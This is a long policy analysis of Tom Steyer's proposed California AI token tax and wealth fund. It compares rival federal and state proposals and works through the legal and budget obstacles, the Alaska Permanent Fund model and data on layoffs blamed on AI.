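Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona spread the risk across several sources of revenue. His Make AI Work for Americans Act, which he introduced in Congress on 24 September 2026, would also create an AI Horizon Fund, a name he had used in a plan published the previous autumn. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), the largest technology companies would pay one tax on their digital advertising revenue, another on AI use (measured by the data their systems generate), and a third on the "excess profits"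 of AI firms.

Revenue from these three taxes would not all rise and fall together. Advertising already brings in a great deal of money, whatever happens to AI. The usage tax would grow with the amount AI produces, but it would cover only output, so a company could feed a long document into a model without being taxed on that input. The tax on excess profits is closest to what Korinek and Lockwood recommend, provided that officials can determine which profits are excessive. If one tax raised less than expected, the others might make up some of the difference, whereas Steyer's fund relied on a single new tax.

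Sen. Mark Kelly would spend the money on paid routes into work that relies on human judgement and physical presence, help for small businesses and higher unemployment benefits. The bill does not guarantee jobs. It has support from union leaders, and Gene Sperling, who directed economic policy for Presidents Clinton and Obama, praised its "admirably detailed revenue proposals" in a statement published by Kelly's office (*Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). The bill had no co-sponsors in late September, and Kelly's office did not immediately answer when Roll Call asked how much the taxes would raise.

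Other members of Congress have proposed taxing things that are easier to measure. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity that larger data centres use, and projected revenue of $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy. That implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which outsiders can check against electricity companies' records. Senator Bernie Sanders would have the largest AI companies pay a one-time tax in their own shares.

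Under Kelly's plan, Congress would start the AI Horizon Fund with $30 billion, so training and benefits could begin before any company had paid the taxes. The fund would repay the Treasury as the taxes came in, but if they fell short, it would still have programmes to run and a debt to repay. Steyer named no money for the period before the token tax raised revenue, so a Californian who lost a job to AI in the governor's first year would have had to wait for a ballot measure, and then for the revenue.

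## What voters, the state constitution and federal law would have allowed

Steyer promised to ask voters to approve the tax, but the law didn't require him to. California's Legislature can impose a new tax without a public vote if two-thirds of the members of each house agree, and Democrats held more than two-thirds of the seats in both. *New Report*, an article hostile to higher taxes in the newsletter So Does It Matter, warned that the Legislature could do this. Even with such a majority, though, a few members from business-friendly districts can block a bill. A ballot measure can also change the state constitution, which the Legislature cannot do alone, and Steyer would have had good reasons to change it.

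| Route | What it takes to start | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|
| The Legislature enacts the tax itself | A bill | Two-thirds of each house |
| The Legislature puts a constitutional amendment on the ballot | Two-thirds of each house | A majority of voters |
| Campaigners propose an ordinary law | Signatures equal to 5% of the last vote for governor | A majority of voters |
| Campaigners propose a constitutional amendment | Signatures equal to 8% of that vote | A majority of voters |

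In 2026 a constitutional amendment needed 874,641 valid signatures to reach the ballot, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). An ordinary law would have needed about 547,000, because the requirement is 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor rather than 8%. Sitting governors have put measures on the ballot this way before. Jerry Brown gathered signatures for a tax measure after he failed in 2011 to get the few Republican votes he needed to put it on the ballot, and voters passed it as Proposition 30 in 2012. Steyer could have afforded to pay for the signature gathering himself.

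### When the money could have arrived

Campaigners can take a measure from final wording to verified signatures in less than five and a half months, as the backers of Proposition 41 did for the 2026 ballot. They submitted their final wording on 12 January 2026, according to GrowSF's *Proposition 41*, a voter guide from a San Francisco advocacy group. The attorney general issued the official title on 11 February (California Attorney General's *Requires Audits of Programs Funded by New State Special Taxes* (2026)), and officials had verified enough signatures by 24 June.

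A measure must qualify at least 131 days before the vote, and initiatives normally go on the November ballot in even-numbered years. The new governor was to take office in January 2027, so the first regular date for Steyer's tax would have been 7 November 2028. As governor, Steyer could have called a special election for late 2027, but the 2021 special election on whether to recall Gavin Newsom cost about $200 million, more than the token tax would raise in a year at the lowest rate estimated earlier. The Legislature could have moved faster. In August 2025 it called a special election on congressional districts for that November, less than eleven weeks later.

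Companies also need time to prepare for a new tax. In November 2016, Californians approved a tobacco tax after a campaign that Steyer helped fund, and the state began charging it the following April. On the same schedule, a token tax approved in November 2028 would have started in April 2029. If companies filed quarterly, the first payments would have arrived that summer, two and a half years into Steyer's term as governor.

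Steyer could not have counted on backdating the tax to make up for the delay. In November 2026 voters approved Proposition 42, which limits when the state can tax things that have already happened, according to *Proposition 42* (2026) by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's nonpartisan fiscal adviser.

A tax passed by initiative is also harder to change later, because California's Legislature cannot amend an initiative unless the initiative allows it. Token prices fall so quickly that a fixed charge would need frequent cuts, and if the measure simply fixed the rate, Steyer would have had to return to the voters for each one. He could have avoided this by writing a formula into the measure or by letting the Legislature adjust the rate within limits.

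### Who else had a claim on the revenue

Three state fiscal rules would have affected how much of the money could pay for jobs. Proposition 98, which voters passed in 1988 to guarantee schools and community colleges a minimum level of funding, has the largest claim. Several formulas set the minimum, and in many years the one that applies gives schools and colleges roughly 40% of the tax revenue in the General Fund, the account that pays for most state services.

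If the token tax had gone into the General Fund in such a year, schools and colleges would have gained about $56 million of the $140 million it was estimated to raise at the lowest rate. The remaining $84 million would have paid the wages of about 1,600 people at $25 an hour, compared with 2,700 for the full amount. Steyer wanted community colleges to train displaced workers, and they receive about a tenth of the guaranteed money, but they could have spent it on other students.

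California's constitution also limits how much tax revenue the state can spend each year. Voters adopted this cap, known as the Gann limit, in 1979, and it rises with population and incomes. Special taxes, which are reserved for one purpose, count towards the limit, but some spending, including spending on infrastructure, does not, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 41* (2026). A new public park would probably be exempt, while care workers' wages and training courses would count. The limit would therefore have given Steyer a reason to favour construction, which employs few former office workers.

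Saving the money would not have avoided the limit either. The constitution counts tax revenue as spent in the year the state puts it into a reserve or trust fund, and on an ordinary reading, Steyer's wealth fund is such a fund. Lawmakers wrote Proposition 2, another 2026 measure, to exempt deposits into the state's rainy-day fund until the state withdraws the money (GrowSF's *14 State Ballot Measures* (2026)).

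A measure can avoid both Proposition 98 and the Gann limit by putting its revenue in a separate fund and amending the constitution so that the money doesn't count towards the school formula or the spending cap. The 2016 tobacco tax measure, which Steyer helped to fund, did this. However, a constitutional amendment needs 60% more signatures than an ordinary law. Schools would also lose their share of the revenue, and the teachers' unions would probably object.

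Voters rejected Proposition 41, which would have closed half of this route by barring exemptions from the spending limit for new state taxes (CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 41, which could have invalidated billionaire tax*). It would also have required the state auditor to look for ways to cut 10% from the cost of each programme that a proposed special tax would fund. A separate initiative sought to prohibit exemptions from Proposition 98 (Ballotpedia's *California Prohibit Exceptions to State Minimum Guarantee for Education Funding Amendment (2026)*).

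No such drafting would have exempted the plan from the third rule, the balanced-budget requirement. Since 2004 the constitution has barred the Legislature from passing a budget in which General Fund spending exceeds the money available, and it forbids most borrowing to cover a deficit. This is a serious problem for a job guarantee because more people ask for work in a recession, when California's income tax revenue drops sharply. The federal government can borrow to pay them, but California would have to cut other services, raise taxes, use its reserves or turn applicants away. According to GrowSF, the Legislative Analyst estimates that even the larger rainy-day fund in Proposition 2 would cover only about half of future shortfalls.

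### Taxing business that crosses state lines

The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have long inferred that a state may not unduly burden that trade. Under the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *Complete Auto Transit v. Brady*, a state tax on interstate business must meet four conditions. The business must have a substantial connection with the state. The tax must apply only to the state's fair share of the business's activity, must not discriminate against interstate commerce, and must relate fairly to what the business does in the state.

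A token tax would probably meet the first condition, because the Supreme Court has accepted since 2018 that large sales into a state are a sufficient connection to it. California would also be less vulnerable than most states to a claim that the tax discriminates against out-of-state companies, because many of the companies that would pay it are Californian.

Dividing the tax fairly among states would be harder. Suppose California taxed tokens where a company processes them and Texas taxed tokens where customers use them. A Texas hospital would bear both taxes if its provider's servers were in California, but only the Texas tax if they were in Dallas. California could avoid this by taxing use by customers in the state, but a bank with staff in Los Angeles and Charlotte may have a single account, and someone would have to divide its tokens between the two states.

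In 2021, Maryland tested these limits by enacting the country's first digital advertising tax. The state expected it to raise about $250 million a year to help fund schools. It taxed revenue from advertisements shown in Maryland but set the rate by each company's worldwide revenue, from 2.5% for companies above $100 million to 10% for those at $15 billion or more, according to AP's *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026). On $10 million of Maryland advertising, a company in the lowest bracket would owe $250,000 and one in the highest would owe $1 million.

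On 14 August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court ruled for Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock, finding that the state's digital advertising tax violated the Constitution's commerce and due process clauses, in part because the rates depended on global revenue instead of activity in Maryland (Alston & Bird's *Maryland Tax Court Invalidates Digital Advertising Gross Revenues Tax* (2026)). The ruling bears directly on Steyer's promise to make Big Tech pay, because the obvious way to define Big Tech is by worldwide revenue. A flat rate on tokens used in California would be much safer legally, but it would also fall on small AI companies.

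### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

Maryland's tax also failed under the federal Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Congress passed in 1998 and made permanent in 2016. The act forbids a state to tax electronic commerce in a way that is "not generally imposed" on similar goods or services bought by other means. Maryland had no statewide tax on billboards, newspaper advertisements or television commercials.

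The Maryland Tax Court's decision in *Apple Inc. v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026) depended on the meaning of "similar", which Congress did not define. The state argued that digital advertising was a new industry, not just billboards moved online. The court disagreed, persuaded partly by a 2013 case in which the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a tax on online advertisements with trackable codes because Illinois did not tax the same codes in print.

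A token tax would look discriminatory if a court thought the AI's work was similar to a service California does not tax, such as a lawyer's review of a contract. Maryland cited two cases that point the other way. In Arizona, ADP used to process payrolls by hand and later rented out software that did the work. The state taxed the software but not the manual service, and an appeals court allowed this because automation had changed what ADP was selling. A court in Washington state likewise let the state tax access to an online research library differently from research by people.

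The Maryland judges set these cases aside because the cases compared software with human labour, whereas digital and printed advertisements are both advertising. On that reasoning, a token tax would be easier to defend than Maryland's tax was. But California would be in an odd position, because its lawyers would argue that AI differs from human work while its governor justified the tax by saying that AI was replacing human workers.

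Comparing AI used over the internet with AI run in-house could cause more trouble. A law firm that sends contracts to a model over the internet is engaging in electronic commerce, but a bank that runs a freely available model on its own servers may not be. A tax on data processed by Big Tech would probably cover the law firm's tokens and miss the bank's, and an AI company could argue that this is the discrimination Congress prohibited in the Internet Tax Freedom Act. Steyer's other formula, a tax on corporate AI use, would apply to both. That broader tax would be easier to defend under the act, even though the state would struggle to find tokens processed inside a bank.

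### Five years in court

A new tax can also remain in legal doubt for years. Five years after enacting its digital advertising tax, Maryland still did not know whether it could keep the money. A county court struck the tax down in 2022, but Maryland's Supreme Court vacated that ruling in May 2023 because the companies that sued had not first used the state's appeals process (Deloitte's *Maryland Supreme Court vacates lower court rulings on digital advertising services tax*). Apple, Google and Peacock did use that process, in separate cases, and in 2026 they won refunds of their 2022 tax plus interest (PwC's *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising tax invalid in three refund cases* (2026)). Maryland appealed in September (MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026)).

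The Maryland Tax Court is an administrative agency whose decisions do not bind California, but they worried officials elsewhere. Illinois, Utah and Washington had passed similar taxes within the previous year, according to TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026). In California, a bill to tax automated advertising sales had failed earlier in 2026 (CalTax's *Court Strikes Down Maryland’s Digital Advertising Tax* (2026)).

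California's constitution forbids courts to stop the state from collecting a tax while a lawsuit over it is under way, so companies have to pay first and sue for a refund. Steyer would have had the revenue before the courts ruled, but if he had spent it on wages and then lost, the state would have owed the money back with interest. A cautious treasurer would have kept much of it in reserve until the ruling, which would have delayed the jobs.

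Maryland also tried to stop companies from adding the tax to customers' bills as a separate charge. A federal appeals court struck down that ban in August 2025 as a violation of free speech. If courts in California took the same view, AI companies could print "California token tax" on every invoice, and voters who saw the charge might conclude that they were paying the tax instead of Big Tech.

### Trump's order on state AI laws

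On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the commerce secretary to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override, or pre-empt, conflicting state laws.

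The order targeted regulation and did not mention taxes. It singled out laws that make AI models alter truthful answers or force companies to disclose information. A token tax would have required companies to report their token counts to the tax office, but states have long required businesses to report their sales. The administration could still have called the tax burdensome and threatened California's broadband funding.

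The task force would have mattered more in court. Federal law generally bars companies from asking a federal judge to block a state tax, which is one reason the Maryland case went through the state's own system. The federal government is exempt from that restriction, so the Justice Department could have sued over the token tax, using the same commerce clause arguments as Apple, and asked a judge to block the tax before California collected anything.

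Congress can override a state tax by passing a law, but a president cannot cancel one by executive order. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. A special tax on AI would not have qualified for the ban's main exception. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban that July. As of late 2026, the Internet Tax Freedom Act was the pre-emption law that had blocked state taxes on technology. Congress could also have passed a new law blocking Steyer's tax before it began in 2028 or 2029.

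### The vote on taxing billionaires

In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, which would have charged people worth more than $1 billion a one-time tax of 5% of their wealth. Many of the few hundred Californians who would have paid had made their money as technology executives or investors, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. The healthcare workers' union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly for healthcare. Steyer gave it qualified support, although he could have owed as much as $120 million on his $2.4 billion fortune.

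Voters rejected the wealth tax by 52.8% to 47.2% in the 9 November count reported in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). It was one of five tax questions on the ballot, and *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (Hwang, Yu and Kuang, 2026) found no consistent mood among voters across the five.

| Measure | What it proposed | Result |
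|---|---|---|
| Proposition 3 | Keep existing higher income tax rates on top earners after 2030 | Approved |
| Proposition 40 | Tax billionaires' wealth once, at 5% | Rejected |
| Proposition 41 | Stop new state taxes from avoiding the spending limit | Rejected |
| Proposition 42 | Ban new state taxes on owning financial assets and other personal property | Approved |
| Proposition 43 | Require two-thirds of voters to approve more local taxes | Rejected |

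These voters did keep a tax on high earners that raises $5 billion to $15 billion a year, and they declined to make local taxes for specific services harder to pass (Yu, *Voters reject initiative to make it harder to raise local taxes*, 2026). Voters in Washington state upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 2026). Voters seem to have been more comfortable taxing rich people's income than their wealth.

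Proposition 40, the billionaire tax, is only partly comparable to a token tax. Its opponents warned that the rich would leave and the state would lose their income tax, but an AI company could not escape a tax on Californian customers by moving to Nevada. Newsom also campaigned against Proposition 40, whereas Steyer as governor would have campaigned for his own measure. However, Proposition 40 applied to only a few hundred people, and almost every voter could be sure of not being one of them. Businesses that use AI could pass the cost of a token tax on to any of their customers, and opponents could easily explain that in a 30-second advertisement.

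Opponents spent $378 million, about ten times as much as supporters, with large donations from Google co-founder Sergey Brin and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. That was less than 0.4% of the $100 billion at stake. A token tax that raised $140 million a year would give AI companies much less reason to spend that much, though they might do it anyway to discourage other states from copying California.

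Proposition 42's ban on new state personal property taxes covers business interests and intellectual property as well as shares, according to the California Attorney General's *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes*. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) pointed out in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* that it also rules out the alternative wealth taxes that some Democratic leaders said they would prefer. California could no longer tax the ownership of AI companies' shares unless voters repealed the ban. A charge on the use of AI appears to remain legal because it does not tax ownership. The companies might still contest the charge where they use models they own, by arguing that it effectively taxes their intellectual property.

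## The Golden State Sovereign Wealth Fund

If voters had approved the token tax and the courts had upheld it, Steyer would have had to decide how much of the revenue to save. A government with a wealth fund invests the money and spends only a small part each year so that the capital lasts. Steyer wanted to build up such a fund for California, but he also wanted to employ people who had just lost their jobs.

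### How Alaska does it

Alaska has run the best-known American fund since 1976. The state's constitution requires it to put at least 25% of its royalties and similar income from oil and other minerals into the Permanent Fund, and state law raises that to 50% for leases issued after 1979. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*, the fund has two parts. Legislators can't spend the principal, which holds the deposits, but with a simple majority vote they can spend the earnings reserve, which holds interest, dividends and profits from selling assets.

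Alaska may withdraw up to 5% of its fund's average value over five earlier years. For the budget year that began in July 2026, the average was $79.9 billion and the withdrawal was $4.0 billion. The fund had grown to $91.9 billion by then, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026), so the state was taking about 4.3% of its current value. Because of the averaging, a bad year in the markets reduces the payout only gradually.

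The principal has weaker protection against inflation. Each year, legislators are supposed to add enough from the earnings reserve to preserve its buying power. This would have taken about $1.5 billion in the year to June 2026. The fund earned 12.42% that year, but legislators approved no transfer. The corporation favours a constitutional amendment that would merge the two accounts and protect the whole fund against inflation.

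Alaska spends part of the withdrawal on a yearly dividend for residents. The 2026 dividend is $1,200, including $200 for energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). Most of the rest pays for public services, and the fund now supplies about two-thirds of the state's general revenue. The dividend and the services compete for the same money. In 2025 Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a dividend of about $3,900, but legislators approved $1,000, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) put the cost of the smaller dividend at $685 million. At that rate, Dunleavy's would have cost about $2.7 billion, or 70% of that year's withdrawal.

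Legislators have also approved larger dividends in election years than in other years since 2020. A payout rule can limit how much they withdraw from a fund, but they still decide who gets the money. According to Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, the dividend peaked in 2022 at more than $3,200 per recipient. By 2025, the withdrawal had grown by 13%, but the dividend had shrunk by more than two-thirds.

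### Spending the tax or saving it

A fund that pays out 4% a year needs $25 billion of capital to provide $1 billion a year, while a state that spends a tax as it arrives needs only $1 billion a year of revenue.

Suppose the token tax raised $1 billion a year in today's money and the state put all of it into a fund. If the fund earned 4% above inflation and paid out that 4%, its capital would grow only through new deposits.

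| Years of deposits | Capital | Yearly payout from the fund | Yearly spending without a fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $40 million | $1 billion |
| 5 | $5 billion | $200 million | $1 billion |
| 10 | $10 billion | $400 million | $1 billion |
| 25 | $25 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

Over its first ten years the fund would pay out $2.2 billion, compared with $10 billion if the state spent the tax revenue as it came in. The fund's total payouts would not catch up with direct spending until the 49th year. By then California would own $49 billion of assets and could keep spending from them even if the tax ended, but this would do little for someone laid off in 2029. At the lowest tax rate estimated earlier, the state could pay the wages of about 2,700 people by spending the revenue immediately, but only about 110 from the fund's first annual payout.

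Alaska had a good reason to accept the wait, because oil runs out and the state wanted an income that would outlast it. AI use is growing, so California would have less need to turn the tax into permanent capital. Recessions would be a better reason to save. Schena notes that Alaska uses its fund to steady the budget when oil prices fall. California cannot borrow to cover a deficit, so it could save token tax revenue in good years and use it to hire people in bad ones. That would require a different kind of fund, with safe assets that the state could sell quickly and no strict 4% limit to stop it from spending everything in an emergency.

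### One tax, at least nine uses

Steyer did not choose between these approaches. In March he promised to invest "the surging revenues from AI's explosive growth" and pay dividends, much like Alaska's fund. In May he promised to earmark money for projects, which would direct at least part of the tax revenue to ordinary spending.

He also used "investment" both for purchases that return money to the fund, as a bond does with interest, and for spending that does not. A few of Steyer's projects could return money. The fund could lend to a housing developer, or own part of a power line and collect fees for its use, and builders would have work in the meantime. This is the most promising way to combine his two aims, though it would tie up the money for decades and might earn less than ordinary shares. Parks and brush clearing bring in no income, so the fund would not recover what it spent on them.

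Across the two plans, Steyer promised the same revenue to at least nine uses: dividends, education, training, guaranteed jobs, infrastructure, clean energy, housing, healthcare and social services. He did not rank them or say what share each would get. Yet $1 billion a year would pay the wages of about 19,000 people at $25 an hour, or give each of California's nearly 40 million residents about $25. To match Alaska's basic $1,000 dividend, the fund would need to pay out almost $40 billion a year. At 4% a year, that would take about $1 trillion of capital, more than ten times what Alaska has built up in fifty years.

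The dividend was the least realistic item on the list, at least for a fund that relied on a modest token tax. It would also have gone mostly to people who still had jobs.

### Three other designs

Other politicians and companies proposed public funds for AI wealth in the same months. Their proposals differed on where the assets would come from and who would receive the money.

| Proposal | Source of the assets | Who would receive the money |
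|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Left to policymakers and AI companies | Citizens, directly |
| Bernie Sanders, June 2026 | New shares equal to half of each large AI company | Everyone in the country, through payments and public services |
| Gavin Newsom, June 2026 | Not specified | Every American, with some money for people who lose their jobs |
| Tom Steyer, March and May 2026 | Token tax | Californians, through dividends, services and jobs |

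OpenAI included a "Public Wealth Fund" in a policy document it released on 6 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would hold a mix of long-term assets, including shares in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens, but OpenAI did not offer to pay for it. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

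Sam Altman had made a more specific proposal elsewhere, which Gardels recounts in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. Altman suggested an annual tax, payable in shares, of 2.5% of the market value of companies above a certain size. If the fund sold none of the shares, it would own a little over a fifth of each company after ten years. Steyer proposed to fill his fund with cash instead, which would have let California choose what to buy but required it to pay the market price.

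Senator Bernie Sanders would take the shares much faster. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in newly issued shares, on any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury. It would pay no cash, but its existing investors' stakes would halve. If the company later issued more shares, including to pay its staff, the government would receive enough of them to keep its 50% stake.

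A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* values the fund at about $7 trillion. A 5% payout would be $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each person in the country. Congress could use the money for direct payments, healthcare, education or housing. The bill doesn't reserve any of it for people who lose their jobs.

It is much less clear how the fund would raise $350 billion in cash. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* reads the bill as forbidding the fund to sell its shares, and notes that the bill does not explain where the 5% would come from. The bill's wording is a little looser, saying only that no payout shall "require" a sale. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, two law professors whose work inspired the bill, expect the fund to sell shares regularly, collect company dividends and support government borrowing. Young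 AI companies that need cash to grow are unlikely to pay large dividends. But if the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its 50% stake in each company would fall to about 30% in ten years, reducing its influence.

On 19 May, Governor Gavin Newsom told a conference in Washington, "We don't need charity. We need ownership", as quoted in NCEO's *California Governor's Executive Order on AI Supports EO*. He called the idea universal basic capital, which The Decoder's *California governor signs first US executive order to protect workers* explains as giving all citizens stakes in shares or funds. Two days later he ordered state agencies to explore it, along with ways for workers to own part of the companies that employ them. The order, announced in his office's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), did not create a fund.

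By late June, Newsom wanted a national fund. In *It's time for a national billionaires' tax and a new social compact*, he proposed a public equity fund that would take "a major stake in the new economy". Part of it could pay for severance, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and support while they look for work. Clanton and Carson (2026), in *Newsom Floats Federal Wealth Tax After California Deal Fails*, noted that he gave few details. He did not explain how the government would acquire the stake. Still, his was the only one of the three that provided for laid-off workers, and in that respect it came closest to Steyer's plan.

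### Why own a share at all?

The best argument for public ownership is that it would work as insurance. If AI replaces many workers, income will shift from wages to the owners of successful companies. Gardels notes that the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all shares. A public fund that owned shares in those companies would gain when workers lost income. A fixed charge per token would be weaker insurance because a company's profits can grow much faster than its token count.

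Bearer-Friend and Polcz also argue that the public has already earned its share, because AI companies trained their models on people's writing, pictures and other data, often without consent, and the models would be worthless without it. This is a reasonable case for some kind of public return, but it doesn't favour a state fund in particular. The training data came from all over the world, so people outside California have as good a claim as Californians.

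The idea had unusually wide support. Schena cites a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans said the government should require AI companies to transfer half their stock to a wealth fund. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) reports that Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, demanded the same 50% as Sanders. Trump and Altman preferred a voluntary arrangement, according to Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who fear that companies would offer non-voting shares in private deals and get lenient regulation in return.

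### Who would control it

Public ownership also gives politicians influence over companies, which Sanders intended. His fund would have seven commissioners, who would appoint company directors and vote the public's shares to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare the commission to the Federal Reserve.

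CEPR, a left-leaning research group in Washington, doubts that this protection would hold. It argues that the Supreme Court has allowed Trump to put anyone he likes in charge of any federal agency except the Federal Reserve, so a fund would give him more power over AI. CEPR instead proposes that all corporations hand over non-voting shares in place of corporate income tax, at the current rate of 21% or a higher one. The public would receive the same dividends as other shareholders.

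Congress faced a similar problem in the 1930s, when it considered what to do with the reserves of Social Security, the federal pension system. Members of both parties worried about political control of so much money, according to the Hoover Institution, and the compromise limited the reserves to special Treasury securities. California has less reason to worry about Trump, but its own legislators have also directed investments. In 2015 they ordered the state's two largest public pension funds to sell their shares in companies that mine coal for power stations. Steyer named no board for his fund and set no rule on how it should vote its shares.

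A government that owns AI shares also has a reason to protect them. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, argue that companies would accept losing stock because they expect to get more back through favourable policies. The conflict would be sharp in California because Steyer's new agency would write rules for AI at work, and a rule that made it harder to replace staff with AI could reduce the profits of companies in the state's own fund. Steyer could have avoided most of this conflict by having the fund buy shares across many industries and countries, since taxing AI did not require the fund to invest in it. But Californians would then have owned little of the AI boom, and he had told voters in San Diego that "we have to have an ownership in this".

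### A state budget that already depends on AI

The fund has a financial reason to avoid AI shares. DW's *Norway wealth fund sounds alarm on AI stock market bubble* (2026) reported that Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's wealth fund, the largest in the world, warned in August 2026 that AI-driven share prices could fall sharply. A sharp fall would hurt California more than most governments because the state taxes the investment gains and stock pay of high earners. In *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), the Legislative Analyst's Office found that the state's income tax revenue had grown at twice its usual pace for three years, largely because of the stock market.

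Even with that money, the office forecast a deficit for the fifth year in a row. Yu (2026), in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*, reports that the gap would be $2 billion in 2027–28 and could reach $15 billion a year from 2028–29, when Steyer's tax might have started. If the market crashed in 2027, the gap could reach $35 billion. A fund invested heavily in AI shares would lose value in the same crash, so it would have less money available when the state most needed it.

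The deficits also weaken the case for saving the tax revenue in a long-term fund. Axios points out that governments usually use wealth funds to invest surpluses, and California had none. Yu reports that Gabe Petek, the head of the Legislative Analyst's Office, said closing a $15 billion gap would require either a new tax bigger than the existing one on top earners or reversing nearly every service expansion since 2019–20. Legislators who had to choose between cutting healthcare and borrowing from a fund meant for the 2050s would probably have borrowed from the fund.

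## Who counts as displaced by AI, and who decides

A job guarantee needs a rule on who can claim it, but Steyer never defined "impacted by AI". Taken literally, the phrase covers almost everyone, including a teacher who has to mark essays written by a chatbot. He presumably meant people who lose work because of AI, but that still leaves much undecided, as four cases show.

A support agent loses her job when her employer hands customers' questions to a chatbot. A software engineer loses his because the company wants to spend the money on AI computing, though no AI takes over his work. A graduate can't find a first job because firms have stopped hiring juniors for tasks that AI now does. A freelance translator loses her clients as they switch to machine translation.

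A displaced worker is usually someone who has lost a job through no fault of their own. That describes the agent and the engineer, but the graduate had no job to lose and the translator had no employer. Steyer seems to have wanted to help at least the graduate. Common Dreams reported that, at the launch, he spoke of young people who were "worried they'll never get a job".

### What employers say about layoffs

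Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for April came out on 7 May, the day before Steyer launched his plan. The firm, which companies hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts US employers announce each month and sorts them by the reason employers give. AI was the most common reason in April, for the second month in a row.

CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* and Common Dreams both reported that 21,490 of 88,387 cuts, or 26%, were AI-related. The percentage is right, but the total has one wrong digit. The firm's own total was 83,387, and using 88,387 would make the share 24%.

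The AI count varies widely from month to month. It rose to 38,579 in May, according to CME Group (2026), then fell before rising again in November. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the firm's data, puts November's count at more than 16 times October's, so October's was at most about 1,300.

| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts blamed on AI | Share |
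|---|---|---|---|
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Giella (2026) gives the total for the year in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* and notes that employers had blamed AI for only 54,694 cuts by the same point in 2025. Overall, though, employers announced 41% fewer cuts than the year before. Most of the employers that cited AI earlier in the year were technology companies, but in November many were insurers and makers of consumer products.

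California employers announced 137,050 of the year's job cuts, according to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). If AI accounted for the same share of cuts there as nationally, it would be responsible for about 28,000 of them. The true figure could be higher because California has so many technology companies. It could also be lower because these are announced cuts, and some take years to carry out. For example, Procter & Gamble's November plan to shrink its product-supply workforce runs to 2030.

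Employers' explanations are also poor evidence of what caused a layoff. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in the firm's April report that technology companies were moving the money for the roles they cut to AI, whether or not AI was taking over the work. The AI count therefore probably includes people like the engineer as well as people like the support agent. Some employers may also blame AI because it sounds better than falling sales. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers, cited in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), 59% said they stressed AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders".

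Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who file a mass layoff notice to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in about the first year and, by contrast, none of them attributed the layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review (2026). They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had talked about adopting AI (HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026)). Employers may be glad to tell investors that AI is saving money, but reluctant to blame it for layoffs on a form that laid-off staff and their lawyers can read. A state that used employers' statements to decide who gets a job would need to know whether employers had reason to overstate or understate AI's role.

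### What unemployment claims show

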